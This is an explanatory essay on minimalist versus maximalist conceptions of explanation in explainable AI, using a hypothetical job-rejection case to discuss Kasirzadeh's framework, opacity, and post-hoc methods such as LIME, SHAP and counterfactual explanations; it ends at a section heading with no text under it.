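# Minimalist and maximalist conceptions of explanation in explainable AI

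## What is a black-box decision, and what is it to explain one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. Much of it concerns systems that score or classify people, such as job applicants, borrowers, patients and defendants. Researchers have never agreed on what an explanation of such an output must contain. In 2019 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named two competing answers the minimalist and maximalist conceptions of explanation. Both concern black-box systems, which are systems whose steps from input to output people cannot follow, either because the steps are too complex or because the system's owner keeps them secret.

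*Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) works through an imagined case that *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) revisits. Nora, a competent candidate, applies for a job at company X. An algorithm sifts the applications and recommends against her, the company turns her down, and she wants to know why. She wants a true answer, not just a coherent story about what happened.

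### From past employees to a rejection

Company X uses supervised learning. A computer receives a large set of past cases, each pairing some inputs with an output that people treat as the right answer, and searches for a mathematical function that reproduces these pairings. Kasirzadeh describes the right answers as the outputs of an unknown function g(x), which the function the computer finds, f(x), approximates. Nobody writes the rules of f(x) by hand. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, that data miners give the computer many examples of past employees and leave it to find the details that best separate the good employees from the rest.

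Someone must first decide what makes an employee "good". The model can only learn to predict a property that somebody has measured, which is called the target variable. In Nora's case, staff turnover is costly, so company X defines a good employee as one who stays a long time, and the target variable is length of stay. Real employers have made similar choices. Barocas and Selbst describe a tool from the company Evolv that estimated how likely employees were to leave. Kasirzadeh's later paper also considers a model that predicts Nora's job performance, which might score the same CV quite differently.

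The inputs are features, which are measurable facts that represent the person. In Kasirzadeh's example, the calculation uses only four features of Nora: age, length of previous employment, level of education and gender.

Training then fits f(x) to the past cases. At the start its predictions are poor, and a loss function measures how poor. One common choice is the mean squared error:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

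Here n is the number of past employees, yᵢ is how long employee i stayed, and f(xᵢ) is the stay the model predicts from that employee's features. Suppose three former employees stayed 12, 30 and 48 months and the model predicts 20, 30 and 40. The errors are 8, 0 and 8 months, their squares add up to 128, and the loss is 128 divided by 3, about 42.7. If an adjustment to the model moves the predictions to 14, 30 and 46, the loss falls to about 2.7. Training consists of many such adjustments.

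Kasirzadeh has in mind a deep neural network, whose adjustable parts are weights. Such a network has an input layer with a node for each feature, several hidden layers, and an output layer. Every connection between nodes has a weight. Each node after the input layer adds up the weighted signals it receives, applies an activation function to the sum, and passes the result on. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

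After training, the model takes Nora's four features and outputs a single score, say a predicted stay of 19 months. The company needs a threshold to turn that score into a decision. If it considers only people with a predicted stay of 24 months or more, it rejects Nora. Kasirzadeh gives her a rival, Aron, whose CV closely resembles hers except that he stayed longer in his earlier jobs. Suppose the model predicts 28 months for him, and he gets the post.

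### Complexity and secrecy

Kasirzadeh calls a system opaque when people struggle to find sufficient reasons to understand why it produced one outcome rather than another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, attributes this difficulty to a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or is proprietary.

Even a toy network for Nora, with four inputs, two hidden layers of ten nodes and one output, has 150 weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything she would recognise as a reason. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that working systems can have internal states of millions of interdependent values. Company X could print every weight and post the printout to Nora, but Sheh and Monteath (2018) conclude in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that,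 for all but trivial problems, such a printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

It is not much easier to follow how the weights came to be what they are. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns the finished function, from learning opacity, which concerns the training process. The paper links learning opacity to three properties that neural-network training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and dependence on context. Anyone who tries to explain Nora's rejection by going back to the training will therefore face this second kind of opacity.

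Secrecy is different from complexity, since a secret function may be quite simple. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula private. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. In January 2026, two job applicants filed a class action against Eightfold AI, which makes software that companies such as Microsoft and PayPal use to vet candidates. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that Eightfold secretly gave applicants a "likelihood of success" score between 0 and 5. They also complain that applicants could neither see nor correct the information about themselves (Fortune, 2026). No court had ruled on these allegations by late February. If the allegations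 are true, the applicants would have the same grievance even if the model were one line of arithmetic.

The remedies therefore differ. A court can order a company to open its files, but that won't make a million weights readable. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity that comes from power structures "shallow" and opacity that comes from the method of processing "standard". Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds technical illiteracy to secrecy and scale, so opacity depends partly on who is looking at the model. The engineer at company X may understand a model that is a black box to Nora.

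### Answers to why-questions

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Kasirzadeh uses the same definition but requires the answer to be empirically or mathematically true. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim divided an explanation into the explanandum, the sentence that describes what needs explaining, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*).

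For Nora, the explanandum is that company X rejected her application. One possible explanans is that the model predicted she would stay 19 months, and the company rejects anyone predicted to stay less than 24. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanans to be true, to entail the explanandum, and to contain a law of nature. This one meets the first two requirements, but it contains a company rule instead of a law of nature. It is also unlikely to satisfy Nora, because she will want to know why the model predicted 19 months.

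An explanation also differs from a justification, which in Miller's usage shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. "Replacing staff is expensive, so we prefer people who stay" justifies a hiring policy. The company could say this sincerely even if the model's prediction for Nora had depended mostly on her age.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than some alternative, and that the context supplies the alternatives. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. He borrows from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber a classification of questions by what they compare, which divides Nora's question, "Why did I not get the job?", into several.

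She may be asking why the company rejected her and not Aron. Their CVs are otherwise so similar that his longer stays in earlier jobs will serve as an answer. The company had only one vacancy, but that doesn't explain the difference, because it applied to both of them. Or she may be asking why 19 months and not 24. The answer then has to describe how f(x) depends on her features, and Aron is no longer relevant. If the same company had put her through to interview a year earlier, she might ask why it rejected her this time. The answer to that need not mention her CV, which may not have changed; perhaps the company retrained the model or raised the threshold.

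Van Bouwel and Weber allow for questions without a foil. These are about how a fact came about, and answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. Miller agrees with those who think people nearly always have a foil in mind, whether or not they state it, and he considers a complete causal answer too great a burden on the listener. In his view, explainers must use the listener's foil to select which causes to give.

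Nora may also wonder why a system like this has any say in her career. Kasirzadeh lists several questions of this kind. Why is statistical and optimising reasoning used to decide about a hire? Why was this learning algorithm used, when another might have favoured her? Why should data about other people affect her chances? These questions concern choices that people made before she applied, rather than anything in her CV, and answering them means justifying those choices as much as explaining them. One could object that the questions are about company policy and not about Nora's rejection. Kasirzadeh includes them because a system with a different design might have produced a different output for the same applicant.

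Other people have different questions about the same decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that a system's builders want to know whether it works as intended, while a person affected by its decision may ask whether the treatment was fair or what to do differently next time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls an explanation good when it fits the recipient's mental model. Because that fit varies with the recipient, the goal and the circumstances, the paper considers the search for a good explanation an ill-defined problem at present. But fit is not enough, since an explanation of the rejection could match everything Nora already believed about hiring and still be false.

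### Built-in and post-hoc, local and global

Company X might have done without a neural network. Suppose it had used this equation:

predicted stay in months = 4 + 0.5 × (average months in earlier jobs) + 1 × (years of education after school)

Nora averaged 22 months in her earlier jobs and studied for four years after school, so her score is 4 + 11 + 4, or 19. Aron, with the same education and an average of 40 months, scores 28. Anyone who can do this arithmetic can see how the model reaches a score. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field's methods, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) say that linear equations, decision trees and rule sets have this built-in interpretability. They warn that when features rise and fall together, as age and length of earlier employment probably do, their coefficients no longer reliably show what each feature contributes.

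A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Company X keeps its neural network, and an analyst feeds it altered versions of Nora's application, watches how the score changes, and reports that the length of her earlier jobs affected it most. The network is still as hard to follow as before, so the report's faithfulness, meaning whether it describes what actually produced the output, is a separate question. That question hardly arises for the equation, because the equation is both the model and the explanation.

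People usually accept a black box for its accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni say that more interpretable models tend to be less accurate, although they grant that simple models compete well on simpler problems. Rudin denies that this trade-off holds in general, especially when the data form a table of meaningful features, as the data in a job application roughly do. Rudin reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more from being able to interpret the results and clean up the data. One engineering project can't settle the matter for hiring, but it gives company X a reason to try the simple equation before claiming that it needs a black box.

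Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single output, for instance that Aron's longer stays in earlier jobs account for the nine-month difference between his score and Nora's. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, for instance that each extra month of average earlier employment adds half a month to the prediction. The equation provides both. Post-hoc methods can aim at either, but Mittelstadt and colleagues caution that a local approximation is accurate only for the part of the model it approximates, so one that is accurate for applications close to Nora's may be wrong for someone with a different history.

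All of these explanations leave a lot out. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and understandability: the full specification of a model and its training data might count as a complete explanation of a decision, but no human could understand it. On the minimalist conception, an explanation is adequate if it gives a particular audience the reason for this output in terms they understand. On the maximalist conception, a full explanation also covers the data, the representation of the person, the objective and the mathematics that produced the output. The two conceptions differ on whether the choices people made before Nora applied belong in the explanation of her rejection, even if she could not follow an account of them.

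## What do the minimalist and maximalist conceptions claim?

In her 2019 paper, Kasirzadeh describes each conception in a single sentence. The minimalist conception requires an explanation to be "understandable by a specific group of people". The maximalist conception requires it to include the findings of data analysis and the technical and mathematical processes that generate the outcome. Since the first requirement is about who must follow the explanation and the second is about what it must contain, one explanation can satisfy both. If an engineer at company X who understands loss functions asks why the model scored Nora as it did, an account of the loss function could be adequate by minimalist standards and also supply part of what a maximalist wants. Minimalists and maximalists disagree when Nora asks. A minimalist lets her understanding limit what counts as an adequate explanation,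 while a maximalist thinks the loss function belongs to the explanation of her rejection whether or not she can follow it. Kasirzadeh grants that lay people may not understand the mathematical parts, but she doesn't consider that a reason to dismiss those parts.

### Five questions about one rejection

Kasirzadeh divides Nora's "why?" into five questions:

1. Which of her input features caused the rejection?
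2. Which of her input features correlated with it?
3. Which statistical assumptions, and which optimisation during training, contributed to it?
4. What part did this particular set of training data play?
5. Which quantifiable features of Nora contributed to the decision?

Answers to all five questions would explain the rejection maximally "from an algorithmic point of view". Even this explanation would leave out company X's 24-month threshold and its decision to follow the model's recommendation, both of which helped keep Nora from getting the job.

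According to Kasirzadeh, most research has asked only which features caused the output or correlated with it. Correlational methods show which features go with which outputs. Causal methods use a causal model to identify which features produced the output. Example-based methods compare the case with similar ones, such as Aron's.

Kasirzadeh adds two kinds of explanation to these. A structural explanation describes how a person is mapped to the network's input layer. Nora's working life enters the network as a number of months, and nothing unmeasured can affect her score. A statistical and optimality explanation describes the rules that training follows to turn past cases into a function, including the loss function and the method that minimises it. She compares this with insurance, where a company sets one person's premium from the past claims of a whole population.

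Kasirzadeh arranges the five kinds of explanation in a hierarchy from most global to most local: structural, statistical and optimality, correlational, causal, and example-based. This hierarchy extends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causation. The levels complement each other, so she sees no need to argue over which is the correct explanation.

The questions and the levels do not quite match. The question about training data has no level of its own, and Kasirzadeh oddly groups it with the questions that "non-data driven" explanations answer.

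She also pairs each level with the assumptions people bring to it. She separates an explanation from its interpretation, which depends on the audience. For example, an institution might think that Nora's dignity matters to the decision and that no measurement can capture it. It could agree that her measured features correlated with the rejection and still find the explanation unacceptable, because it objects to reducing her to those features.

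### What the 2021 paper changes

Kasirzadeh's later paper replaces the five levels with six kinds of explanation in two groups. Design explanations cite choices people made in building the system. Feature-based explanations cite how an output depends on, or correlates with, particular inputs.

| Kind of explanation | Example for Nora | Place in the 2019 hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Design: training data | The model learned mostly from employees much younger than her | A question, but no level |
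| Design: representation | Four measured features stand for her | Structural |
| Design: mathematics and objective | Training minimised squared error in predicted length of stay | Statistical and optimality |
| Feature-based: correlational | Short earlier jobs go with low scores | Correlational |
| Feature-based: causal and counterfactual | With longer earlier jobs she would have reached 24 months | Causal, with counterfactuals under example-based |
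| Feature-based: example-based | Aron, with a similar CV but longer jobs, got the post | Example-based |

The new grouping treats training data as part of the design, because somebody chose the data. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a dataset that covers only applicants under 24. An algorithm trained on it learns different patterns than it would from applicants of all ages.

The larger change is that Kasirzadeh adds values and stakeholders to form what she calls the RVS framework (reasons, values, stakeholders). The six kinds of explanation supply the reasons. People judge those reasons by ethical and social values, and their needs and values differ. Her stakeholders include philosophers and social scientists as well as the people who build, run or are subject to the system.

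One of Kasirzadeh's examples shows a difficulty with bringing values into explanation. Suppose gender is among the model's features and Nora's gender led to the rejection. Kasirzadeh holds that "because she is female" would not be a good explanation, even if it were true and Nora understood it, because the system should never have used gender. But Nora, or her lawyer, would want this explanation. It accounts very well for the rejection, even though it is a bad justification for it. People can use values to decide which explanations to look for and what to do about them, but whether a reason is creditable does not affect how well it explains a decision.

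### The argument for the maximalist conception

Kasirzadeh does not set out her case in numbered steps. Put together from the two papers, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choices made in designing a system determine its outputs.
2. Whatever determines an output partly explains it.
3. Explainable AI has social aims, including trust, accountability and public debate, which feature-based explanations alone do not meet.
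4. It is easier to cut a full explanation down than to build a thin one up.
5. Thin explanations let firms hide the main reasons for their decisions.
6. Therefore, where a decision has serious consequences, explainable AI should aim for the full explanation.

She argues that design determines the output, since changing the training data, the features or the loss function might change the result. Suppose three past employees had exactly the same features as a new applicant and stayed 10, 14 and 51 months. A model that minimises the mean squared error for these three will predict the average, 25 months, and the applicant clears the 24-month threshold. A model that minimises the average absolute error will predict the middle value, 14 months, and the company will reject the same applicant. If the three had stayed 10, 14 and 18 months, both models would predict 14, and the choice of loss function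 would make no difference. To find out whether it made a difference for Nora, someone would have to retrain the model with another loss function.

Kasirzadeh gives much less support for the step from determining to explaining. She writes that the choice of loss function partially determines why the system rejected Nora, "so it (partially) explains this decision". One of her comparisons is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which was partly explained by the design of a stability system that relied heavily on one sensor. This is persuasive for a crash, where everyone wants to know what went wrong with the aircraft, but Nora's question may be different. If Nora wants to know why the company preferred Aron, the loss function doesn't explain that, because the same loss function produced his score. If she wants to know why the model predicted 19 months and not 24, it may be part of the answer. So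 the premise should say that what determines an output explains it only in relation to some questions. Philosophers also disagree about whether mathematical facts can explain anything without citing a cause.

Kasirzadeh's argument about the social aims only partly succeeds. She is right that a saliency map, which highlights the inputs a model responded to most, does not show why anyone should trust the prediction, but it does not follow that information about the design would produce trust. She cites no experiment in which it did, and she proposes, as future work, testing whether people judge explanations differently when they know the values behind a system's design. Nora might well trust company X less once she learned how it had picked its training data, and she might be right to. The argument is stronger for accountability and public debate, because people outside the company cannot object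 to its using length of stay as a measure of a good employee unless they know that it does. Kasirzadeh also draws on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, who was concerned with whether a society's legal and economic order directs knowledge towards private gain or the public's benefit. That concern is a reason to make design choices public, whether or not they explain anything about Nora.

Kasirzadeh makes the claim about cutting down and building up in a single sentence of the 2019 paper and gives no argument for it, but it is plausible. Someone who has the full account can leave out the loss function, but nobody can work out the loss function from a statement that Nora's earlier jobs were short. In 2021 Kasirzadeh adds that people may shorten her framework if they can justify doing so. Cutting is still hard, because it takes judgement to know which two facts out of two hundred a particular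 person needs.

Kasirzadeh warns that such hiding is possible but gives no example of a firm that has done it. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who favour short explanations, also warn that an explainer could attribute a decision to an acceptable-sounding feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. They propose a dialogue in which the person receiving an explanation can challenge it. A longer explanation doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a company can also bury the main reason deep in its documentation.

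Kasirzadeh does not ask for full explanations in every case. She writes that they might be pointless when the outcome has no significant impact, as with systems that sort pictures of cats or identify dog breeds for entertainment. She puts hiring, medical diagnosis and predictions of reoffending at the other extreme, but does not say how to classify the many systems in between, such as one that decides which job advertisements people see. She also accepts that a partial explanation may be all that a particular end user wants. Her technical discussion covers only deep supervised learning, although she expects the points to extend to other learning algorithms.

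### Explaining, recording and telling

Readers of this debate easily confuse three claims: that facts about the design are part of what explains an output, that someone should record those facts, and that the company should tell them to the person it has judged.

Each can be true without the others. If the engineer who chose Nora's four features left without writing down why, the choice still helped to produce her score and remains part of the explanation. Company X might have good reason to record its loss function for auditors, even if retraining showed that the choice made no difference to Nora. And an auditor may need a complete file on a decision, while Nora needs only two sentences about it.

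Kasirzadeh's definitions and her argument from determination concern what explains the output. Her point about cutting down explanations concerns records, because a company can only shorten an account it has kept. The worry about hiding information concerns both what companies record and what they tell people. The most common objection to the maximalist conception, that no applicant could understand a loss function, is a reason only against telling Nora about the loss function.

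Someone can therefore be a minimalist about what people are told and nearly a maximalist about what records are kept. Mittelstadt and colleagues come close to this position. They want explanations for the people affected to be selective and to compare the outcome with an alternative. They also say researchers must work out which records a system has to retain so that people can contest its decisions and auditors can examine abnormal events afterwards.

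### Was the field really causal, post-hoc and audience-bound?

Kasirzadeh presents her proposal as a correction to earlier work. In her view, researchers who drew on philosophy had concentrated on causal explanation, and most technical work had tried to relate outputs to input features in terms lay people could understand.

Two of the field's best-known papers mostly support Kasirzadeh. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller describes explainable AI as an agent "revealing underlying causes" of its own or another agent's decisions, and focuses on everyday explanations of particular events. Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which he excludes non-causal explanations from his survey because they pose different challenges. Her 2019 claim that he "entirely dismisses" them is too strong, and in 2021 she writes only that the survey does not discuss them. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise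 conclude that the field is in effect asking for everyday explanations, which need to cite no more than the causal relationships between a model's variables. They urge researchers to develop interactive post-hoc methods.

*Explanatory pragmatism*, a paper on medical AI, reports that researchers increasingly treat explainability as dependent on context, audience and purpose.

Even these sources contain exceptions, although the best counterexample is much older. Mittelstadt and colleagues list understanding the training algorithm among the field's goals, and Kasirzadeh herself (2021) mentions methods that approximate a network's design, for instance by extracting a decision tree from it.

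*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that used a record of its own design to explain its advice about digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. An earlier program, the Digitalis Advisor, could translate its code into English. For example, it could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try the program and voice their questions. When one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

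The programmers needed this kind of knowledge to write the Advisor, but the Advisor could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. He gave an automatic programmer a set of medical facts, such as that low potassium and high doses of digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. He also gave it principles of treatment, such as reducing a drug's dose if a patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. Starting from the goal of administering digitalis, the programmer split each goal into narrower ones, such as anticipating toxicity, until it reached simple operations like multiplication, and it stored the whole tree of goals.

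*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, by Swartout, shows how the new system answered a physician who asked why it requested the patient's potassium level. The system found the principle behind the request, filled in the relevant facts and translated the result into English. It explained that low potassium and too much digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so it reduces the digitalis dose if potassium is low. When the physician asked a second question, about calcium, the system gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

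The explanations given by Swartout's XPLAIN were causal and intended for physicians, but they drew on the system's design and were not post-hoc. So the characteristics that Kasirzadeh associates with the minimalist approach do not have to go together. XPLAIN also provides the best evidence for her remark about cutting explanations down and building them up, which she does not argue for. XPLAIN could shorten its second answer because the full account existed. The medical reasons could not be recovered from the old Advisor's code because the programmers had never put them there.

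This does not refute Kasirzadeh's claims about deep learning. She confines her discussion to it, and her 2021 paper cites later work by Swartout in a footnote on opacity in other kinds of AI. Company X also could not simply copy XPLAIN. XPLAIN's automatic programmer worked from reasons that people had written down, so its record consisted of reasons. A record of gradient descent is a long list of small changes to weights, each made only because it was expected to lower the loss. The company could record why its staff chose length of stay as the target, or why they chose those four features, since they presumably had reasons for those choices.

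*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) credits XPLAIN and its successor, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, with capturing design knowledge. Post-hoc methods remain prominent. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) concentrates on them but also covers mechanistic methods, which try to uncover the internal structures that drive a model's behaviour. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends breaking models down in this way so that technically proficient people can analyse how the models generate their outputs. This goes deeper into the model than a list of influential features does, but even a complete map of the network that scored Nora would not show why someone decided to predict length of stay.

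### Two other ways to divide the subject

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three forms of transparency. Scientists depend on systems that are often impossible to make fully transparent, but she thinks one of these forms may be enough for a given task. Functional transparency is knowledge of the system's algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. (This is unrelated to Kasirzadeh's structural explanations, which concern the representation of a person.) Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

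Any of these can exist without the others. If a software fault had recorded Nora's 22 months in earlier jobs as 2, an expert could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and never find the mistake. Creel's own example of a hardware problem is cosmic rays corrupting data in balloon-borne telescopes. She also discusses risk scores that rely on a defendant's number of past arrests. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, such data bring racial bias into sentencing. Detecting this bias requires knowing how the data were collected, which the algorithm and the code do not show.

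Her analysis partly supports each side. All three forms are necessary to remove opacity completely, which is close to the maximalist's position. But a doctor who wants to check a computer's diagnosis would find a step-by-step account of the calculation useless, and would gain more from a short list of the symptoms that mattered.

Creel also describes a case that complicates the distinction between feature-based and design explanations. Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of what it classified as dumbbells, and the pictures had arms attached. They suspected that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. They had used a post-hoc method on a finished network to learn about its training data, which Kasirzadeh counts as part of the design. Her division therefore sorts explanations by their content and does not settle which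 methods can discover it.

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) distinguishes four kinds of explanation and gives none of them priority. A diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model contributed to a particular output. An expectation explanation describes how the model behaves in general. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, and a role explanation addresses whether the system is suited to the position people have given it. Yao draws an analogy with a patient who receives the wrong medicine. Knowing that the prescriber was a doctor does not help explain what went wrong, but it matters if the question is whether that person was allowed to prescribe at all.

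For Yao, truth and understanding are separate tests, and an explication that people understand should rest on an accurate diagnosis of the model. Yao also offers the maximalist a way to defend the step from determining to explaining. Yao adopts an account of causation on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second or its probability. Company X's loss function and training data can then be ordinary causes of Nora's rejection, so the maximalist can include them without accepting non-causal explanations. But a cause is relevant on this account only if it makes a difference to the contrast the person has asked about, so adding more causes does not automatically make an explanation better. In the example of the three past employees, the loss function makes a difference when they stayed 10, 14 and 51 months, but not when they stayed 10, 14 and 18 months.

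Like Kasirzadeh, Yao uses the example of air accidents. A flight recorder preserves the state of the aircraft just before a crash, but investigators also look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and they recommend ways to prevent another accident. Yao suggests that researchers call methods that only show what happens inside a model "AI model diagnostics". A report that short earlier jobs lowered Nora's score would be a diagnostic in this sense, and company X would still have to account for letting a prediction about length of stay decide who gets an interview.

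## What can a post-hoc explanation of one decision show, and how far can it be trusted?

Company X could produce a diagnostic of Nora's rejection in several ways. Three of the best-known post-hoc methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. Their results are easiest to judge on a model small enough to check by hand, so suppose that company X scores applicants with this formula and hires anyone who reaches 3:

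score = 0.5 × (years in longest job) + 0.3 × (years of experience) − 0.4 × (years of career gap)

Nora's longest job lasted 2 years, she has 6 years of experience, and she once took a year out of work. Her score is 1.0 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 2.4, so the company rejects her. The average applicant, whose longest job lasted 4 years and who has 5 years of experience and half a year out of work, scores 3.3. Suppose the analyst can't see the formula and can only submit applications and read the scores.

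### A simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The analyst makes many copies of Nora's application, changing the years in each field a little, and the black box scores every copy. The analyst then fits a simple model to the scores, usually a linear one with only a few features, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

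In symbols, LIME selects the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here x is Nora's application, z is an altered copy, f is the black box, g is the simple model and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight. The squared term measures how far the simple model's score is from the black box's. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which might depend on how many features g uses. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight at exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts about 37% as much as an exact copy, and one at distance 2σ counts about 2% as much.

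Because company X's formula is linear, LIME can recover its weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. A neural network would have different slopes in different places, so the coefficients would describe only the region around Nora. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even within that region, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The analyst can at least measure how well the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies, and report that figure with the explanation.

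LIME can expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. The paper that introduced LIME gives the example of a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who learned this would know that the classifier was likely to fail on messages from other sources.

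### Sharing out the difference from the average

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on earlier attempts to explain models with Shapley values, and named their method SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is Nora's score minus the average prediction, which is 2.4 − 3.3, or −0.9.

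Imagine that the analyst begins by knowing nothing about an applicant, so that the best guess at the score is 3.3, and then learns Nora's details one at a time. Her 2 years in one job lower the expected score by 1.0, to 2.3. Her experience raises it by 0.3, to 2.6, and her career gap lowers it by 0.2, to 2.4. In many models the size of each step depends on the order in which the details arrive. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average step over every possible order:

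φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the expected score when the analyst knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. When i is years in the longest job, S can be empty, contain only experience, contain only the career gap, or contain both. The fractions for these sets are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding years in the longest job changes the expected score by −1.0 in every case, so its Shapley value is −1.0.

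The step stays the same because the formula is linear and the example treats the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee show that under those conditions each value is the feature's weight times the person's difference from the average. For Nora this gives 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1.0 for her longest job, 0.3 × (6 − 5) = +0.3 for experience and −0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.2 for the gap.

Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature counts for at least as much as before. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for sharing out a total, but it is less clear that Nora wants a total shared out. Suppose a different company gives one bonus point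 to applicants who have both a degree and a licence, and compares a woman who has both with a man who has neither. Whichever qualification is added first adds nothing and the second adds the whole point, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though she would lose the whole point if she lacked either one.

The values are also measured relative to the average applicant, not the threshold. Nora's +0.3 for experience means that she has more of it than most applicants, but even more experience would have got her the job.

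### The smallest change that would have got her hired

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Such statements are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and Wachter et al. argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

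Finding a counterfactual resembles training with the roles swapped. In training, the computer holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Here it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the application, x′, to make this quantity small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered application misses the target score y′, and the second is large when it strays far from Nora's real application x. The computer increases λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

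d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much people typically vary in it. Changing a feature that varies widely therefore costs little. This distance also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which makes them easier to understand.

Nora needs another 0.6 points. She would have got them with 1.2 more years in her longest job (0.5 × 1.2) or with 2 more years of experience (0.3 × 2). Both statements are true, but acting on the first would mean staying with one employer, while a string of short contracts could satisfy the second. Her career gap lowered her score, but without it she would still have scored only 2.8, so no counterfactual about the gap alone exists.

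The other applicants determine which of the two counterfactuals the computer finds. If the median absolute deviation is 1 year for the longest job and 3 years for experience, the distances are 1.2 and about 0.67, so the advice is to get more experience. If it is 2 years for both, the distances are 0.6 and 1, so the advice is to stay in her current job. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and think that offering several counterfactuals will often be better. But Nora could not learn from any number of them why a year in one job earns half a point, or why it should count at all.

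Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, they asked what changes would have produced an average prediction. When they used an ordinary squared distance and restricted race to its two recorded values, the answers included a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The distance given above produced sensible answers, and for both black students it changed their race to white, which was evidence that the prediction depended on race. They warn that if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, this doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race, because each counterfactual describes only some of what a decision depends on. Nora could receive either of her counterfactuals and never learn that her career gap had lost her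 0.4 points.

### When the methods disagree

Applied to one rejection, the three methods give these results:

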